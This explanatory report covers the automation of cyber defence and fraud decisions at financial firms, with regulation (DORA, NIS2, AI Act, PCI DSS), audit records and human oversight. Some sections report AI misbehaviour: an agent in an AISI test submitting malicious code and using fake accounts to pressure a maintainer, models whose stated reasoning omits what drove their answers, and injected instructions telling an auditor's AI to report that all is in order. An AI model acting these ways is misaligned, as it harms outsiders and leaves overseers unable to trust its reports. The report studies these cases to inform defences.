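As with declined payments, the company chooses *C* and may leave out the harm a mistake does to its customers. UK regulators require banks to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can tolerate. Banks can use these tolerances as a starting point for including harm to customers in *C*. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the most mature firms now measure impact tolerance by the value and volume of disrupted business as well as by duration. In an industrial plant, where a wrong action could injure someone, no sum of money is a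 satisfactory *C*.

### The case for speed

Until recently, the argument for faster defence rested mostly on forecasts. Martin reported in September 2026 that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But on 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

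The attackers use what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model search for weaknesses and exploit them one after another. Developers originally built them so that companies could test their own defences. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes no new kind of attack. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's account of the incidents, in which attackers tried many of an organisation's internet-facing services in quick succession. Some services went down, and in other cases the attackers gained a foothold for further activity. The frameworks are cheap because they can run on open models or on illegally resold access to closed ones.

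A SOC whose analysts take an hour to answer an alert is likely to respond too late to an attack program that needs only minutes. The frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, which strengthens the case for automatic containment because a clear signal raises *p*. The NCSC warns that later versions may be quieter.

But the agency also thinks that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. For example, a company that leaves an old password in a public file needs to remove it more than it needs an agent to respond to anyone who finds it. The report is therefore much stronger evidence for faster patching and containment of single machines than for letting software shut down whole services.

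Attackers' tools are likely to improve. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the network had no planted flaw, and says the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so it does not show whether a quick automatic response would have stopped either model.

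### The case for caution

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows and detects attacks. The update used a type of detection rule that required 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

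Removing the update only required deleting one file, but many machines crashed before they could download the correction, so staff had to go to them and repair them by hand. An action is reversible only if the means of reversing it still works afterwards. An AI agent would create the same problem if it isolated the server that analysts use to reconnect isolated machines.

People wrote the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024, and an automated checker with its own bug approved it. No AI system made the decision. The failure is still directly relevant to AI because CrowdStrike sent the update to every customer at once, including those who had chosen to delay new versions of the software. If it had first sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited, only about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control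 over them.

Installing a patch in stages takes time, and an attacker who can exploit a flaw within hours may reach the last group of machines before they are patched. A company can reduce this risk by blocking the vulnerable feature at its firewall while it tests the patch on a few machines. The block is easier to remove than a bad patch, so it is a better candidate for automation.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders face a more general disadvantage. *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026) starts from a researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. When an exploit works, the attacker's software has a signal that it succeeded. Martin reports that a defender's software has no such signal and works on live systems, where a wrong firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant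 to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

Taken literally, that would rule out the mail filters and laptop isolation that companies already rely on. His argument is much stronger for servers, where *C* is large and success is hard to measure. He does accept some automation and suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports for analysts.

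His own agency is planning to go much further. On 7 July 2026 the NCSC set out Cyber Shield, a project to use frontier AI to "identify, reduce and resolve our national cyber risk", as quoted by SecurityWeek. The plans described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* include automatic blocking of known malicious domains and agents that find and mitigate vulnerabilities on their own. Blocking is much easier to reverse, since unblocking a website takes seconds, while a mistaken fix in a hospital's network could take days to repair. The NCSC intends to test the project in targeted areas first, and Chismon describes safe autonomous defence as an unsolved problem.

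### What DORA and NIS2 require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025, comes close to encouraging automation. Article 9 allows firms to use automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyberattack, and requires them to design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly. A bank can therefore cite Article 9 to support letting software isolate laptops.

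DORA requires firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their software, hardware and security settings. Its detailed technical standards also require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request and carry it out. An agent that writes, approves and installs its own patch would probably break this rule. In an emergency, a firm can document, assess and approve a change after making it, provided it has a procedure with adequate safeguards. Software could therefore install an urgent patch at night under such a procedure, as long as a person reviews it afterwards.

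Firms can also approve a routine in advance, such as "isolate any laptop that shows these three signs, up to 20 an hour". That fits DORA fairly well because the approver knows what the software will do. It fits less well when an agent chooses its own steps, because nobody can test and approve a change the agent has not yet chosen. Strelczuk suggests in *From AI Regulation to Resilience Practice* that resilience teams can govern AI with the continuity controls they already use. That is probably right for fixed routines, but for open-ended agents the controls would have to apply to the list of permitted actions.

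NIS2, an EU directive of 2022, covers energy, transport, health, water, digital infrastructure and other important sectors. For financial firms, DORA's rules on risk and reporting apply instead. NIS2 requires security measures "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk but does not specify which actions a person must approve. Under its recitals, member states should promote AI that improves the detection and prevention of attacks. Managers must approve and oversee their organisation's security measures, and member states must ensure that they can be held liable for breaches of these rules. A power company director who approves autonomous shutdowns therefore has a personal reason to find out how they work.

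Both laws also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

| | First notice | Fuller report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Within 72 hours of the first notice | Within a month of the latest fuller report |
| NIS2 | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within a month of the fuller report |

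A firm's own defences can cause an incident that it has to report. Under DORA, more than two hours' downtime in a critical service is one of the thresholds for a major incident, so mistakenly shutting down the payment server could qualify if it also met another threshold, such as the number of customers affected. Automation can also make it unclear when the time limit for reporting starts. If software detects and contains an attack at 3 a.m. and an analyst first reads about it at 8 a.m., the firm may have become aware at either time. It is safer to count from 3 a.m. and have the software alert someone immediately to anything that could be reportable.

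Neither the UK's operational resilience rules nor the US incident notification rule for banks bans automatic containment. The UK has not copied DORA, but its financial regulators require banks to keep important services within their impact tolerances, whether an intruder or the bank's own software causes the disruption. US banks must notify their federal regulator of a serious incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred.

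### What regulators and cyber agencies advise

British financial authorities encouraged firms to automate cyber defences in 2026 but did not require it. In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury suggested that firms consider automated, AI-enabled defences that can match attackers' speed. On 19 November the Bank, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA published non-binding practices on AI. These encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot patching", which updates a system without interrupting it, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). The regulators published the practices alongside a separate consultation on cyber resilience, which closes on 26 February 2027.

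The reason for the advice is that attackers with advanced AI may exploit a flaw within hours or days, where they once needed weeks or months, so quarterly patching is too slow. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 64% of respondents said patching and vulnerability management had gained the most management attention because of frontier AI.

Hot patching lowers *C* because the service stays up while the patch is applied, but it doesn't help if the patch is faulty, as the CrowdStrike update was. The regulators also caution that advanced AI can give different results when it assesses the same system twice, so firms need to validate its output. They say human oversight must be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". "Risk-based" oversight is compatible with fully automating minor actions. The requirement that oversight be able to change outcomes is harder to meet for a shutdown,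 because an analyst who learns of it an hour later can restart the system but cannot undo the hour of downtime.

A firm needs more than a good model. In a review that the FCA published in September, firms reported that they found and analysed weaknesses better as models advanced. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) explains the review's term "harness engineering", which covers the environment, controls and processes around a model that make its output useful, safe and reliable. A firm would also set a cap of 20 laptops an hour in the harness.

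The advice is much more restrictive for industrial systems, where computers control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries say that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings. CISA also warns that a model of an industrial process may become less accurate over time, and that AI may bypass a safety process. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, one of the guidance's four principles covers safety practices, which include human oversight and adding AI to incident response plans.

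Caution makes sense with industrial equipment because turning it off is not always safe. If a security agent disconnects a controller in a chemical plant, the reaction continues without it. An operator may have to bring the plant to a safe state first, which requires knowledge of valves and temperatures that a security operations center rarely has. An agent could still detect an intruder in the plant's network and block the intruder's external connection, as long as nobody needs it to run the plant.

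CISA, the NCSC and their partners warned in 2026 that AI agents accumulate privileges and can behave in ways that are hard to predict. *Security after signatures*, an article by the security vendor Darktrace, summarises the advice as assuming unexpected behaviour and designing controls around it. In August the NCSC also called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can work without reaching anything else. Sandboxing is easy for an agent that studies a virus but very hard for one that isolates laptops, because that agent has to act on the real network.

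### How well AI does the work

Most studies have tested AI as an analyst's assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) gave 148 security professionals two realistic alerts from cloud systems, one about file storage and the other about failed logins. Those who used an AI investigator finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate than those who worked by hand. Dropzone AI, which makes the tool, was the alliance's partner in the study. Investigating two prepared alerts is also much easier than handling a night of real ones.

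Results from working SOCs are more modest. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), by Bono, Grana and Xu of Microsoft, found that organisations resolved incidents about 30% faster after adopting the company's security assistant. The researchers could not rule out other causes of the improvement.

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at a security company sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain a command or a piece of code, or to improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. Only about 4% of the questions asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

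AI does worse in tests where it investigates alone. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built *ExCyTIn-Bench* from the logs of eight simulated attacks on a Microsoft cloud network and asked models 589 questions about the attacks. The best model scored 0.37 out of 1. A few months later Microsoft reported about 0.56 for GPT-5, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the early score is a poor guide to current ability. Because models improve so quickly, a company has reason to repeat its own tests before each change of model.

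Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had a small language model propose several possible actions at each step of incident response. The model then predicted how each action would affect the recovery and discarded those that seemed unhelpful. On logs from past incidents, the estimated recovery under its plans was up to 22% faster than under those of much larger models. The experiment did not repair a live network, so it could not measure how many business functions a bad plan would have broken.

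The evidence on writing patches is the strongest. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. They found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. An average task cost about $152. In October 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed each one before submission.

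A patch that passes its tests may still break something the tests do not cover, and nobody in these projects measured how often an automatically installed patch took down a working service. The triage and response studies mostly measured speed and correct answers, but a company setting a threshold also needs to know how often the software isolates a healthy machine and what that costs. The company can collect these figures by running the software for some months in a mode that only records what it would have done.

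*When AI leaves the lab*, a post about the work of Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to real use. The British government is therefore trying models in its own defences. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* explains that the NCSC and AISI see room for AI in hardening systems and detecting threats. Both uses can do a lot of good before anyone has to trust an agent to disconnect systems.

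### An agent that acted against a stranger

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack computer systems. During the tests, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. AISI found no resulting harm. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AISI also found unsanctioned behaviour involving OpenAI models.

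The tests gave the agents internet access, with the models' usual cyber safeguards turned off. According to AISI's statement, quoted by Cyber Daily, the institute had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The testers had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because they thought models with alignment training would not need the instruction.

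AISI later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model, when asked separately, often recognised that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

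A SOC agent doesn't normally have orders to attack anyone, but it has powerful tools and a goal that it sometimes can't achieve by permitted means. Suppose it must stop an intrusion that comes from a supplier's server. It can block the connection, but it can end the intrusion at its source only by breaking into that server. That would generally be a crime under the UK's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, neither of which has an exception for striking back.

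As with a spending limit, a written instruction to leave outsiders' systems alone would be a weak safeguard, so the company should restrict the agent's access. The agent's tools should work only on machines in the company's own inventory, and its internet connection should reach only the few addresses it needs. It does not need the ability to create accounts on other websites. Exposed passwords are also a risk. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means that included reusing exposed credentials. The agent should also be allowed to give up on a task, for example by handing the case to an analyst with a note of what it tried.

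## What must the records show for an automated decision to pass an audit?

A security agent that gives up on a case can leave the analyst a useful note of what it tried, but an auditor can't treat the note as proof, because the agent wrote it. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, makes the same point about disputed transactions. An agent will explain itself confidently, but the other party wants to know who authorised the deal, within what limits, and what happened. Those answers have to come from records that other systems made at the time.

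### Four things to establish

An auditor who picks out one automated decision needs to establish that:

- the firm, and the customer where relevant, had permitted it;
- the approved version of the system made it;
- the system used particular data, which the auditor can still look up; and
- a named person was answerable for it.

Ordinary software logs help mainly with the version and the data. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a small firm's guide, describes agent reviews that fail even though all the logging worked, because nobody can say what input the model received, why it selected a tool or whose authority it had. For answerability, which needs its own evidence, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* asks for a named reviewer, that person's powers, the events that trigger a review and the escalation route, and says an organisation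 chart is not enough.

### The record of one held payment

This invented record is based on the earlier example of the £900 invoice with hidden instructions, but here the bank's fraud model stops the agent's payment. A "fingerprint" is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its fingerprint will no longer match the one on record.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
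|---|---|---|
| Record number | H-004417, plus the fingerprint of H-004416 | Whether anyone has removed or changed a record |
| Time | Order received 1 December 2026, 02:14:07.31 UTC; hold placed 02:14:07.42 | The sequence of events and the legal deadlines |
| Payment | £900 transfer to a plumber's supposed new account, on the instruction of agent A-17 | What the agent asked for |
| Input references | Snapshot S-88213 of the payment history, session and payee data at 02:14, with its fingerprint | Which data the model used |
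| Model version | Transfer-fraud model 7.3.1; model committee's approval dated 12 October | Whether the approved model ran |
| Rule version | Hold rule 41; head of fraud's approval dated 20 November | Who answers for the policy |
| Score | 94 out of 100; payee's account two days old, with six other payers that morning | Whether the bank had specific reasons |
| Threshold | Hold at 90 or above | Whether the rule required a hold |
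| Mandate | M-2093: invoices up to £1,000 each, until 31 December; payment within limits | What the customer had allowed |
| Action | Software held the payment alone; bank told the owner at 08:05; deadline to release or refuse, 7 December | Whether this was a delegated decision, and whether the bank gave notice |
| Reviewer | Analyst 0382, 08:40 to 08:52; phoned the owner on the number on file; may release up to £10,000 | Whether someone with real power looked at it |
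| Outcome | Owner said the plumber had not changed banks; analyst refused the payment at 08:53; confirmed fraud | Whether the hold was right |

An auditor can run the stored data through model 7.3.1, which should give 94 again, and then apply rule 41. The version number alone is weak evidence of which software was running, so the auditor also compares that software's fingerprint with the one in the approval file. The bank can complete the mandate entry only if it has seen the customer's instructions to her agent. Today the entry would usually have to read "not supplied".

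The reviewer entry includes the twelve minutes and the phone call because they are better evidence of a real review than a name, which shows only that someone clicked a button. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures arise when people are unclear about who has delegated what or do not really exercise their oversight, and that records of inputs, outputs and model versions miss these failures.

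The outcome is easy to leave out of the record because it may arrive months later, in a complaints system that isn't linked to the fraud system. Without the outcome, the bank can't calculate how often its model is wrong.

### Who has to keep logs, and for how long

The AI Act's logging rules would not apply to this payment, since fraud detection is not on the high-risk list, but they will apply to a lender's credit-scoring system from December 2027. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that firms can spot risks and substantial changes and monitor how the system works. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the match. Because there is no such list for credit scoring, a lender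 could record every input and output and still leave out the threshold, which an applicant who was refused a loan would want to know.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of firms that use them. Financial firms must keep the logs with the other documents that financial services law requires. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a lender that rents its scoring system needs a contract that gives it the logs.

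The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, current version 2024) covers card data, and the card networks impose it by contract. Under the Council's *PCI DSS Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022), an "account" can identify a process as well as a person, so the term covers an AI agent's account. The standard limits such accounts to the access they need and allows shared accounts only in exceptional cases. The security company hoop.dev, in *PCI DSS for AI Agents*, expects an assessor to ask whether the agent logs in as itself and whether every access can be traced to it in the logs.

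Each log entry must record the user, the type of event, the date and time, whether the event succeeded, where it came from and what it affected (WithPCI's *10.2.2 Audit logs* reproduces the wording). These entries can prove that agent A-17 opened a customer's card record at 02:14, but not that it had a good reason to. A firm can therefore pass its PCI assessment and still be unable to justify any automated decision. The Council's AI principles, which Payment Savvy's *Payment Data and AI Tools* dates to September 2025, add advice on logging AI activity but keep AI systems under the existing standard.

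DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance, also covers technology that a firm buys from suppliers. The firm remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties and must keep a register of its technology contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A bank that rents a language model for fraud investigations can therefore demand documents and visit premises, but the bank cannot learn from either why the model closed a particular alert. DORA's technical standards also require firms to log access, system changes and network traffic, and to protect the logs from tampering.

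| Rules | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Logs of high-risk systems | Six months |
| PCI DSS | Logs of systems that handle card data | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available |
| DORA | Security and system logs | The firm sets a period to suit the purpose |
| EU and UK anti-money-laundering rules | Customer and transaction records | Generally five years after the relationship ends |

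A firm that keeps each log only for the minimum period may lose evidence it needs. Under EU and UK payment law, customers generally have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Suppliers delete their own copies much sooner. Darinor gives OpenAI's default retention period for business users as 30 days, with no retention under some contracts. The guide recommends collecting the evidence in the harness, the software around the model, because all the model's inputs and requested actions pass through it.

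### Testing the model as well as the decision

The record shows that the model scored the payment 94, but not whether that score is sensible. To judge that, an auditor looks at the model's validation, the testing that shows whether the model works as intended and where its limits are.

The best-known standard for validation was SR 11-7, which US regulators issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance divides validation into three parts:

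- **Conceptual soundness:** do the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense?
- **Outcomes analysis:** how do the model's outputs compare with what actually happened?
- **Ongoing monitoring:** does the model still perform as products, customers and markets change?

Banks generally validate a model before first using it. A bank that has to use a model sooner should limit its use or monitor it more closely. If a supplier keeps the model's code secret, the bank still has to understand the model's design and monitor its results. Internal auditors normally check that the validation was rigorous rather than repeat it.

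Outcomes analysis is difficult for fraud because when a bank declines a payment and the customer never complains, the bank doesn't learn whether the payment was legitimate. The bank learns more from payments it holds, because an analyst usually finds out whether they were fraudulent. It can also let through a small random share of borderline payments and count the frauds, if it is willing to absorb the losses.

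SR 26-2 sets no enforceable requirements, and banks will not face criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which a footnote calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and it does not treat simple fixed rules as models. In the example, it covers the statistical model that produced the 94. It probably does not cover hold rule 41 on its own, and it does not cover a language model that reads the invoice for the analyst. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of these tools under the general expectations for all their activities.

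The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has since filled part of the gap. In April it promised, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. On 4 November it published a framework for its examiners, mainly for generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure and how much power they have, not by how sophisticated they are. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

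Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that this framework creates no new requirements either. The framework shows what examiners may ask about. A bank may, for instance, document what an agent is and isn't for, which data it can access, what it can do and when a person must step in. It may also need to adapt its validation to systems whose answers vary or that a supplier keeps updating.

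US regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for their examiners.

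### Why language models are harder to audit

An auditor who reruns a conventional fraud model on the same data should get the same score, but a language model may give a different answer even with its randomness setting at zero. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The answers varied mostly because the server processes requests in groups whose size depends on other users' traffic, and the size of the group changes the order in which the server adds numbers. This produces tiny rounding differences, which occasionally change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

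Most of the 80 answers differed only in wording, which would not matter to an auditor. But an agent that is nearly undecided about an alert could close it in one run and escalate it in the next. If an auditor replays 500 decisions and five come out differently, the replay alone can't show whether the model varied or someone tampered with the record.

The researchers also fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that group size no longer mattered. All 1,000 answers were then identical, though in one test the new version took about 60% longer. A bank that runs its own model can choose to accept slower answers in return for identical ones, but a bank that rents a model can do so only if the supplier offers the option.

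Suppliers may also replace a model without changing its name, or keep the model but change the safety filters and hidden instructions around it. An auditor who arrives a year later may find that the system that made the decision no longer exists.

The hardest problem is that a model's own explanation can leave out what influenced its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

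The researchers planted those hints, so the results may exaggerate the problem in ordinary work. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used pairs of plain questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and justified each one. The rate ranged from 0.04% for the best model to 13% for the worst. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But an attacker's hidden instructions are much more like a planted hint than a plain question, and the auditor most needs the model's stated reasoning to be accurate when there has been an attack.

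FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of an industry framework for financial firms, calls for records of agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Records of reasoning are worth keeping because they sometimes reveal a mistake or an attack. But the firm should label the reasoning as the model's account, not as the reason for the decision. This distinction matters in EU law. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A plausible account that a model generates afterwards does not meet that test.

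### What each remedy can prove

| Remedy | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned model version | The same model was in use throughout | Whether it would answer the same way again, and for how long the supplier will keep it |
| Stored inputs and outputs | What the model read and answered | Why it gave that answer |
| Signed records | Nobody has changed the record since | Whether the record was true when the system wrote it |
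| Fixed rule for the final step | Why the action followed from the facts or score | Whether the facts or score were right |
| Testing in bulk | How often the system is wrong | Whether it was wrong this time |

Signed records are weaker evidence if the firm holds all the signing keys. In the sample record, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, so changing one entry breaks every later link. A dishonest firm could still rebuild the whole chain. A firm can rule this out by giving each day's final fingerprint to an outside party, which learns nothing about the customers from it. The agent should not be able to edit the stored records. Signed mandates are useful evidence of what the customer permitted, but not of why the agent chose a particular shop.

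A single decision is probably easiest to audit when a fixed rule makes the final choice. Suppose a language model reads the invoice and the payee's history and finds that the account is two days old and that six other people have paid it today. A rule then holds any payment to an account less than a week old with more than five payers in a day. The auditor can check both facts against the bank's records and rerun the rule to get the same result, so the model's reasoning hardly matters. But the rule misses any warning sign its designers didn't think of. The bank can let the model refer those cases to an analyst without letting it block the payments.

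Some decisions can't be reduced to a rule, such as whether to believe a customer's explanation for a large transfer. For these, the firm has to show that the system is reliable across many decisions. *Agent Risk Management*, a practitioner's essay, says examiners tend to ask what standard the firm set, how it tested the system, whether the system passed, and whether an informed outsider would find the approach reasonable.

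A bank can test whether a detail that should not matter, such as the customer's name, affects decisions by changing it in 2,000 past cases and rerunning them. If 60 decisions change, and far fewer change when the bank reruns the cases unaltered, the name is affecting the results, regardless of the reasons the model gives.

Bulk tests need more cases than firms may expect. Suppose an agent wrongly closes 2% of alerts and a supplier's update raises this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a bank must test each version on about 3,800 alerts whose correct answers are known. A large bank can collect that many, but a small payment firm may have to rely on tests its supplier has run for many clients. Even a good result does little for a person whose account the system wrongly froze, because she still needs someone to review her case.

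### How much is too much to keep?

Storage is no longer much of an obstacle. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens (word fragments) while investigating an alert leaves about 400 kilobytes of text to store, so 10,000 investigations a day would fill only about 4 gigabytes. The difficulty is that the text may include customers' emails, invoices, medical bills and the names of people who have never dealt with the bank.

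The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and requires firms to delete it when they no longer need it. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, data protection law takes precedence on how long firms keep logs. PCI DSS flatly prohibits shops from keeping a card's three-digit security code after a payment has been approved or declined, even in encrypted form. If a shopping agent's harness records everything the agent types at a checkout, the audit trail may contain that code and break the standard.

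Firms can avoid much of the conflict by storing a reference and a fingerprint instead of another copy. The sample record, for example, points to a data snapshot instead of repeating the customer's history. But a fingerprint can only confirm that a document is the original. Nobody can use it to recover a deleted document, so the document and its fingerprint need matching deletion dates. Masking card numbers before the text reaches the model also protects the log.

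The bank can also keep more data for some decisions than for others. For a payment that went through without trouble, it needs little more than the version, score, threshold and action. A hold or refusal justifies keeping the full inputs until the customer's deadline to dispute it has passed. The bank should also keep full inputs for a random sample of approved payments, because an auditor who sees only the holds can't find the frauds the model missed.

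### When the auditor uses AI too

Auditors have as much reason as banks to use AI, since there can be too many log entries for a person to read. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows assessors to use AI but describes it as "a Tool, not an Assessor". Human assessors remain responsible for every finding and final decision, according to the Council's announcement, *New Guidance Integrating Artificial Intelligence into PCI Assessments*. An assessor who passes a shop with shared agent passwords is therefore responsible for that decision, even if AI summarised the evidence. Assessors must also tell clients that they use AI and obtain their consent.

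Suppliers want to automate more of the audit. In *Revolutionizing PCI DSS Assessments with AI*, Chang and Delbello (2025) told a Council meeting that AI speeds up interviews, evidence review, sampling and quality checks. Their final slides describe AI agents that plan and carry out whole audits while people govern and train them. This could technically meet the Council's rule, but an assessor who had read none of the evidence would be responsible for conclusions they hadn't checked, much like a clerk who approves 400 accounts an hour.

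Using AI to audit logs also creates a risk that human auditors never faced. A complete log of an attack on an agent contains the attacker's instructions, and the auditor's AI system may follow them when it reads the log. An attacker who instructed a payment agent to change an account number could, in the same text, instruct any AI system that later reads it to report that everything was in order. The auditor's system should therefore have no power to alter the records or close a finding, and a person should independently sample the logs and read the originals.

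## What oversight has been proposed, and does it work?

Regulators, banks and technology companies have proposed seven main ways to keep people in charge of automated decisions. A person can approve every action, or only those above a limit. Two people can approve the same action. Someone with the power to stop the system can watch it as it runs, or someone can review a sample of its decisions afterwards. A second AI system can check the first, and a named senior manager can be accountable for the whole arrangement.

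Human approval works best for a small number of serious decisions, when the reviewer has time to investigate. It is a poor safeguard for thousands of routine decisions, because people who review that many tend to approve what the AI system decided even when it is wrong.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

From December 2027, Article 14 will require suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. That covers a lender's credit-scoring system but not a bank's fraud model. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

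- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
- halt the system safely, using a stop button or something similar.

The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Apart from the two-person check on remote biometric matches, Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions. A lender covered by a GDPR exception could let its software refuse loans while staff watch the results and step in when something looks wrong.

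The AI Act's duty on automation bias is limited. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the supplier only has to make awareness of the bias possible, although much of the bias comes from how the firm using the system organises the work. A supplier could comply by putting a warning on the screen, even if the lender using the system gives its staff only 30 seconds per application.

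### What regulators and industry propose

The UK has no equivalent of Article 14. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, instead describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work, and considers how well the senior managers regime would work for each. The examples here come from its table on risk and compliance.

| Person's role | Example | Can a senior manager still answer for it? |
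|---|---|---|
| Operator | An analyst asks AI to summarise a customer's file | Yes |
| Collaborator | An investigator and AI build a money-laundering case together | Yes |
| Consultant | AI sorts alerts and proposes which to escalate | Yes, if people challenge its proposals |
| Approver | AI investigates and drafts a suspicious activity report, and an analyst approves it | Yes, but overseeing the process is harder |
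| Observer | AI pursues investigations and adapts how it detects crime, while people monitor it | In law, yes, but meaningful control is hard to prove |

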